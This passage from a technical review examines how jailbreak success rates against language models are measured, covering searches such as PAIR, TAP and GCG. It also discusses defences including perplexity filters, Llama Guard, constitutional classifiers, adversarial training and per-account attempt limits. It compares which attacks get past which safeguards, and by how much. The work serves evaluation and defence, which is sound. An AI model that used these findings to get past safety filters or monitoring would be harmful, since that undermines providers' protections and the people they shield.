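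Success rates are also hard to compare across categories of harm. A study may report that a model is weaker on fraud than on hate speech, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests in the two categories. The difference may only show that one list of requests was easier. The comparison would be meaningful if the requests were a sample of what users send, because the rates would then describe how often the model fails in use.

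### The best setting and all settings together

PAIR has several settings, and a paper that reports one success rate has usually chosen among them. Maple and colleagues propose publishing two more figures:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded

The best of their nine PAIR settings succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral-7B, and the mean across settings was 39.7%, giving a variant sensitivity of 0.425. Union coverage was 88%. They conclude that the best rate is unrepresentative and that the three versions of the attacker's instructions complement each other because they succeed on different requests.

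The data support these conclusions less well than they seem to. The mean includes searches of one and two rounds, which had fewer attempts. Among the three-round searches alone, the mean is 59% and the variant sensitivity only about 0.14, so most of the 0.425 reflects the length of the search. Union coverage also has a larger budget, since it combines three searches. At three rounds, the versions failed on 47%, 45% and 31% of requests. If those failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 ≈ 7% of requests and coverage would be 93%, higher than the measured 88%. The natural control would be to run the best version three times, which might have covered as many requests.

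The success rate of *bijection learning*, an attack that teaches the target a code and sends the request in it, depends on whether it is counted for one setting or across all of them. Across 36 settings on Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests. A setting picked at random would succeed on 16% on average, while trying all 36 would succeed on every request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on only 17% of requests, but 43% succeeded under at least one setting.

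Researchers also need to distinguish the best single setting, used for every request, from the best setting for each request, which may differ from one request to the next. The first gives PAIR's 69% and the second gives the 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers call both "Top-1".

### Whether a success can be repeated

A best-of-K rate counts a prompt that works once in K tries the same as one that works every time. The strictest alternative counts only prompts that succeed on all K tries, which happens with probability p^K if each try succeeds independently with probability p. With p = 0.5 and ten tries, the best-of-ten rate would be 99.9% and the all-of-ten rate 0.1%.

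Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, applied an all-of-ten rule to jailbreaks from PAIR, TAP, Best-of-N and the multi-turn attack Crescendo against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N ranked in the same order under both rules.

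The drop disappeared completely when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which suggests that it came mostly from the judge giving different verdicts on repeated calls. Crescendo's all-of-ten rate was 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0 and 86% at 0. The paper presents the drop as evidence that jailbreaks often succeed by luck, but the test shows little about how often the target would give the same harmful answer again. The precision of the figures is also unclear, because the paper describes a test set of ten requests in one place and 1,000 in another.

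Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes no extra work and removes this source of variation, but the setting is less dependable on a commercial target. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching responses 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. A researcher who sends each prompt once to a commercial model at temperature 0 may therefore see only one of several possible responses.

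### Queries, helper models and computation

Two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in the resources they need and in their risk of detection by the provider. The resources may include queries to the target, calls to attacker and judge models, and computation. These needs and risks don't rise together. Each step of GCG runs the model hundreds of times, but on the attacker's own hardware, where a provider can't see it. Each step of PAIR sends one query to the target and makes one call each to an attacker model and a judge model. Tan and colleagues equalised only the number of target queries across the methods they compared, and let each method keep its own judge and stopping rule.

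Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure computation, which they can add up across all the models involved. Running a model takes roughly

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

so an attacker model with 7 billion parameters that processes 500 tokens needs about 7 trillion operations. They add the cost of the target, the attacker, the judge and any gradients. They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent per request, and read off how much computation it takes to reach 50%.

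The table shows results on 200 HarmBench requests with at most ten steps per request. Each cell gives the success rate after ten steps, then the computation needed to reach 50%, in trillions of operations. The template attack picks one of eight fixed disguises at random for each attempt.

| Target | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%, 22.8 | 97%, 38.9 | 73%, 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, early safety training | 50%, 52.4 | 42%, not reached | 31%, not reached |
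| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90%, 25.7 | 79%, 72.4 | 54%, 503.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86%, 21.2 | 98%, 31.3 | 36%, not reached |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 83%, 24.5 | 75%, 44.8 | 67%, 189.0 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR and the templates had nearly the same success rate, but PAIR needed 1.7 times as much computation to reach 50%. On the final version of Tulu 3, the templates succeeded more often and needed less computation, even though PAIR uses an attacker model. Extra safety training of Qwen3 4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%. At the smallest budgets, however, PAIR did better against the retrained model than against the original, and the success rate at ten steps alone does not show this. The protection also varied between categories of harm, with about a fivefold difference in the computation the template attack needed to reach 50% on the retrained model.

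The paper ran GCG for only a small fraction of the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues used. It also reduced PAIR to a single line of attempts in which the attacker saw only a yes-or-no verdict. The totals in the table are safer for comparing attacks than for estimating how much computation an attack would take. By the paper's formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge, which reads about 2,000 tokens, takes 32 trillion operations, more than several of those totals.

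### Detection and the cost-aware rate

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that queries to the target should be treated separately from computation, because each query gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The amount of computation an attacker uses is irrelevant to a provider watching for suspicious users.

The arithmetic for repeated attempts also applies to detection. If a provider has a 2% chance of flagging each query, independently of the others, it will flag at least one of 90 queries 84% of the time. Suppose it closes the account at the first flag, and each query has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with no other limit would get an answer before being caught only about a third of the time. These percentages are invented, and measured ones are scarce, but they show why a search of 90 queries may be much weaker against a monitored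 service than in a laboratory.

Menon and Cheng build the number of queries into the success rate. For each request, let S be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, k the number of queries after the first, and N the most that k can be. The score is

score = max(0, S − c × (k / N)²)

with c = 0.2, and the cost-aware rate is the average score over all requests. A success on the first query scores 1. One that uses half the budget scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95, and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. A failure scores 0 however many queries it used.

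They tested the measure on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, with up to 20 steps for PAIR and 250 for GCG.

| Target | PAIR, plain | PAIR, cost-aware | GCG, plain | GCG, cost-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 13.6% | 54% | 45.33% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 24.8% | 46% | 39.00% |
| Zephyr-7B | 60% | 48.0% | 53% | 45.07% |

All three of PAIR's cost-aware rates are exactly 0.8 times the plain rate. This would happen if every success used the full budget, and Menon and Cheng write that PAIR ran for all 20 steps. But the original method stops at the first success, so either the program kept running after succeeding or it recorded the full budget instead of the step that succeeded. Either way, the cost-aware rates only rescale the plain rates and don't show how quickly PAIR works.

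GCG's discount varies between 15% and 16% because k is the step at which its loss was lowest. But those steps run on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, so the argument about detection doesn't apply to them.

The formula also divides k by each attack's own budget, so a success on PAIR's last step and one on GCG's last step both score 0.8, although PAIR took 20 steps and GCG took 250. With a common N of 250, PAIR's largest discount would be about a tenth of a percentage point. Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the plain rate next to the cost-aware one, which at least lets readers undo the discount. A plot of success against the number of queries would contain the same information without a choice of c or N.

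### What a report must state

Recommendations from Nguyen, Monteuuis, Maple and Chouldechova and their colleagues overlap considerably. Together they suggest that a reader can interpret a success rate only if the report states:

- what counts as a success, including any score threshold, and whether the rate counts requests or single responses;
- which requests the researchers used, how they chose them, and which rule a helpful answer would break;
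- the exact version of the target, its system prompt, its temperature and its other generation settings;
- the attacker model, its instructions and every setting tried, with the mean and the union next to the best result;
- the maximum number of queries per request, the number of parallel lines and the stopping rule, with success rates at several smaller budgets;
- the success rate of the unchanged requests, asked once and asked as many times as the attack was allowed;
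- the judge's version, instructions and temperature, whether it also guided the search, how many acceptances a success required, and its error rates on responses from this attack and this target;
- the calls to attacker and judge models and the computation, counting failed searches as well as successful ones;
- the variation between complete runs of the experiment.

Most of this information is easy to record during the experiment, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The result for each request is particularly worth keeping because it lets others compare two attacks request by request. With 50 requests and a success rate near 50%, the measured rate can be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

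A short report on the book-club chatbot could cover the essentials as follows, using invented numbers. PAIR got the chatbot to reveal the ending for 31 of 50 questions within 20 queries each, and for 27 within ten. Two readers who knew the novel checked every success. Asking each question 20 times without changes revealed the ending for 12 of the 50.

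## What stops a prompt search

The book-club chatbot's only protection was its tendency to refuse. Its owners could hinder a search by training it to refuse more reliably, screening incoming prompts, screening outgoing answers, giving the attacker less information to learn from, or limiting how often one person can try. Commercial developers combine several of these defenses. Researchers have tested screening far more than limits on attempts.

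### Screening for strange text

The simplest screen measures *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Suppose a question about the novel has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 10. If someone adds twenty tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to about 4,600, so a filter can easily tell the two apart. A readable prompt gives the filter almost nothing to detect. The attacker in PAIR or TAP is a language model, so it writes text to which language models assign high probability, whatever the request.

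Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on prompts from PAIR and GCG. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain JailbreakBench requests, so that all of those would pass. They also tested SmoothLLM, which makes ten copies of each prompt, randomly changes 10% of the characters in each copy, and follows the majority of the ten responses.

| Attack and target | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
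|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 48% | 40% | 25% |
| GCG, Vicuna | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 1% | 0% |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both stopped nearly all GCG attacks, whose strings stop working when a few characters change. The perplexity filter hardly affected PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. The large drop on GPT-3.5 is odd for a filter that checks only the prompt, and may be partly because GPT-3.5 answered differently when given the same prompts again. SmoothLLM more than halved PAIR's success on Vicuna, but it runs the model ten times for every prompt and garbles ordinary users' prompts.

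### Static and adaptive tests

All the figures in that table come from *static tests*. Chao and colleagues used PAIR to find prompts on the undefended models, then sent the finished prompts to the defended ones. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker searches against the defended system and can revise a blocked prompt like any other failed prompt.

A filter can be much less effective against a search than in a static test, even if the attacker learns nothing from being blocked. Suppose each new prompt has a 10% chance of success, and a filter blocks 90% of the prompts that would have worked. In a static test with one stored prompt per request, the filter reduces success by 90%. In a search, it lowers the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 1%, but a search of 90 independent attempts still succeeds about 60% of the time.

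Mehrotra and colleagues ran an adaptive test with TAP on nine models, each with Llama Guard behind it. Llama Guard checked every prompt together with its response and replaced the response with a refusal if it classified the pair as unsafe. The table shows success rates and mean queries on the usual 50 requests for four of the nine models, all four of which are now obsolete.

| Target | TAP, no guard | TAP, with Llama Guard |
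|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90%, 28.8 | 84%, 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94%, 16.2 | 96%, 50.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 98%, 16.2 | 78%, 28.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60%, 116.2 | 44%, 107.9 |

TAP's average success rate across all nine models fell only from 78% to 73%. On GPT-4o, the guard tripled the number of queries without preventing any more jailbreaks. PaLM 2 is the only one of the four on which the drop in success is clearly more than chance. The guarded and unguarded searches probably also differed in some other way, because PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 48% with the guard in place, which a guard can't cause.

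A static test makes the same kind of filter look much stronger. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran Llama Guard on prompts that TAP had found against unguarded models and on the responses to them. TAP had succeeded on 98% of requests against the open model Mistral-7B, but only 8% of its attempts passed the filter on both prompt and response. The targets and details differ from those of Mehrotra and colleagues, so the type of test does not explain the whole gap. Still, a filter that stops nine in ten stored attacks may do little against a search that can keep trying.

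### Classifiers on prompts and answers

Xin and colleagues compared six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. For each filter, the table gives the share of TAP's attempts on Mistral-7B that got through, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged, and the delay it added.

| Filter | TAP attempts that passed | Harmless requests flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
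| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 11% | 12% | 40.67 s |
| o3, a reasoning model | 1% | 14% | 7.22 s |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack because it flagged every request, harmful or not. Of the usable filters, o3 missed the fewest attacks but wrongly flagged one harmless request in seven. Filters would wrongly flag fewer requests in ordinary use, since the harmless requests in the test, such as questions about the history of a weapon, were deliberately similar to harmful ones.

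Screening both the prompt and the answer helps less than it would if the two checks failed independently. Llama Guard missed 13% of TAP's prompts and 31% of the responses, so independent misses would have let about 4% of attempts past both checks. The measured rate was 8%.

A filter also tends to miss the prompts that get past the model behind it. Morasso and colleagues sent all the prompts from their extended version of TAP, including the failures, to two guard models. In their counts, summed over the five attackers, 43% of all prompts passed Llama Guard 3, compared with 82% of those that had succeeded against GPT-OSS 120B. For the stricter Granite Guardian, the figures were 22% and 71%. Wording that hides a request's purpose from the target often hides it from the guard too, so a filter's average catch rate overstates the share of successful prompts it would catch. A second filter on the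 target's answers might still stop some of the attacks that get through.

Anthropic's filters are the best documented in commercial use. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects and had a language model generate training examples from it. They added attacks written by an automated red-teaming model. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on Anthropic's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

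The 95% figure comes from a static test. The evidence on adaptive attacks comes from people Anthropic paid to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking an early version and found none, but that version refused far more harmless requests than the later one. Anthropic has since written that participants in its bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

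Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that uses less computation and judges each answer together with its prompt. A probe on the model's activations, which requires almost no extra computation, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. On a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with an earlier figure of 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new design. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the new system adds 3.5% as much as the older one did.

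Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. At the older rate, they would have found between three and four on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is therefore at most suggestive evidence that the new system is more robust.

According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the classifier system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a search for prompts that get the model to help with fraud would face only the model's training and whatever other filters the company runs.

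### Training on the prompts a search finds

Developers can also make the target model less likely to comply by using deliberative alignment or safety reminders. Another method is to run an automated attacker against the model and add the successful prompts to its training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of how a developer tests a model's resistance to jailbreaks. All its jailbreak tests use the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models such as GPT-Red had written against earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker. Astra refused at a high rate, well above its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this gap exists because the prompts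 were designed to defeat the earlier models.

In the other test, attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. The model passes only if none of the attempts gets unsafe help, so the rate OpenAI reports is the reverse of a best-of-K rate.

Astra improved on earlier models here too, against attackers unlike those in its training. This is better evidence that the training generalises than the static result is.

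OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker to resist prompt injection, a related problem. It reports that the share of malicious instructions the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 90 attempts would fall from 97% to 17%, so a persistent attacker would still sometimes succeed.

A model can be trained to be more robust without wrongly refusing more requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the GPT-5.6 models and refuses fewer harmless ones.

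### What the attacker gets back

Most companies already withhold some feedback, such as token probabilities and their models' unedited reasoning. Whether it would help to withhold more depends on how well attackers do without feedback.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried up to four kinds of attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of five judges. One of the attacks, PAIR, covered only about half of the requests.

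| Attack | Uses feedback? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | no | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The last row counts individual prompts, six for each request. Even if every success was on a different request, the fixed disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. Known tricks now rarely work on these models, but searches still find some prompts that do.

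On Fable 5, TAP succeeded twelve times as often as a single rewording, partly because this version of TAP could send up to 24 prompts per request (3 + 9 + 12). On Fable 5.1, the single rewording did nearly as well as the whole search, so hiding the model's responses from the attacker would have given very little protection.

In the same study, Fable 5 responded to 56.1% of TAP's attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. Among the prompts they answered, TAP's success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP therefore came from withholding replies, which also leaves the attacker with no text to analyse.

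Another option is to answer with a less capable model. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, the system falls back to Opus 4.8. This doesn't prevent a jailbreak, but it limits how useful a successful one can be. The fallback also affects people with harmless questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the range of biology questions that trigger it sometimes comically broad.

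### Limits on repeated attempts

PAIR and TAP send each prompt in a new conversation, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect that the same user has asked for the same thing thirty times. A provider that keeps records by account can detect this, and can then use a classifier that would be too weak as a filter.

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of an attacker's prompts and 1% of everyone else's. If the provider blocked each flagged prompt, 80% of the attacker's prompts would still get through, and 1% of harmless prompts would be blocked. If the provider instead acted on an account's third flag, it would catch 96% of attackers and 0.3% of ordinary users within 30 prompts. These figures are invented and assume that flags are independent. In reality flags cluster, since a biologist or a security engineer may set off the classifier every day.

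Companies describe measures that could stop a prompt search but publish little about how well they work. OpenAI lists offline detection and threat disruption as layers of protection, alongside refusals and classifiers. Its system card adds that Astra can apply a stricter standard to users flagged as potentially high risk, refusing more requests that could serve either good or bad ends. This lowers an attacker's chance of success without closing the account, but users flagged by mistake will also get more refusals. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic requires Fable users to accept 30 days of data retention. Stored records make it possible to look for a search afterward, though that may not be the reason for the rule.

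Account limits are more useful against someone who needs answers to many questions, as a complicated weapons project would require, than against someone who wants a single answer. Franco found that searches usually succeeded within one or two rounds of refinement, which may be before a provider has collected enough flags to act. The limits also depend on the provider recognizing that the attempts come from one person.

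### Searches as tests before release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The first, static test shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but only the new rounds can find new ones. OpenAI also used jailbreaks from automated searches to improve the classifiers around GPT-5.6.

Smaller developers can use garak, an open-source scanner that includes TAP and PAIR. A live search also needs an attacker model and a judge model, so garak leaves live TAP and PAIR off by default and runs a stored list of prompts that TAP found earlier. A clean result from the default scan shows that the chatbot resisted those prompts, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot would resist a new search.

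The PAIR test's settings also need checking. The documentation describes the test as TAP with PAIR's settings, but the listed defaults include a branching factor of 4 and off-topic pruning, neither of which PAIR uses. Unless the program overrides those values, a developer who reports a PAIR result from this tool has run a form of TAP.

Testing before release can also lead a company to accept more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and acknowledges that they will block some harmless uses. They make fewer such errors than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This doesn't imply that attacks have a low success rate, since a search can find many minor failures without finding a severe one.

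### Comparing current models with older ones

In 2024, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests against Claude 3 Opus. In Franco's study, it succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests against three of that model's successors. Anthropic's models have probably become harder to jailbreak, but these results don't show by how much.

Part of the gap comes from differences in judging. Mehrotra and colleagues counted a success whenever GPT-4 gave a response a 10, while Franco required agreement from four of five models. That panel upheld only 54.4% of the successes that TAP's own scorer had reported on Opus 4.8. By the scorer's count, the rate would have been about 16% instead of 8.52%. Franco's TAP also used at most 24 prompts per request, compared with 340 in Mehrotra's version, which would lower its success rate. Its attacker was a newer model, altered so that it would not refuse, which would raise the rate. The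 studies also used different requests, and Franco's extend to subjects such as medical and legal advice, where it is harder to say which answers are harmful.

Even the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is uncertain. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a newer attacker and a different scorer guiding TAP. The panel rejected 40% of the successes that the first scorer reported on Fable 5, but only 6% of those that the second reported on Fable 5.1. A false success ends a search early, so the searches on Fable 5 lost more chances to find a real one. This can't fully explain the higher success rate on Fable 5.1, because the success rate of a single rewording, which involves no search, also rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Either the newer attacker is much more persuasive or Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show which.

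OpenAI's results for Astra aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tested the model without its production classifiers, used its own attackers, and reported the defender's success rate at a chosen number of attempts.

Other recent models vary widely in how well they resist these attacks. Claude 4 Sonnet resisted nearly every request from the reasoning models, while a strong attacker running TAP usually defeated GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 120B is an open model, so anyone can run it without a filter, an account or a limit on attempts, which leaves its training as the only defence.
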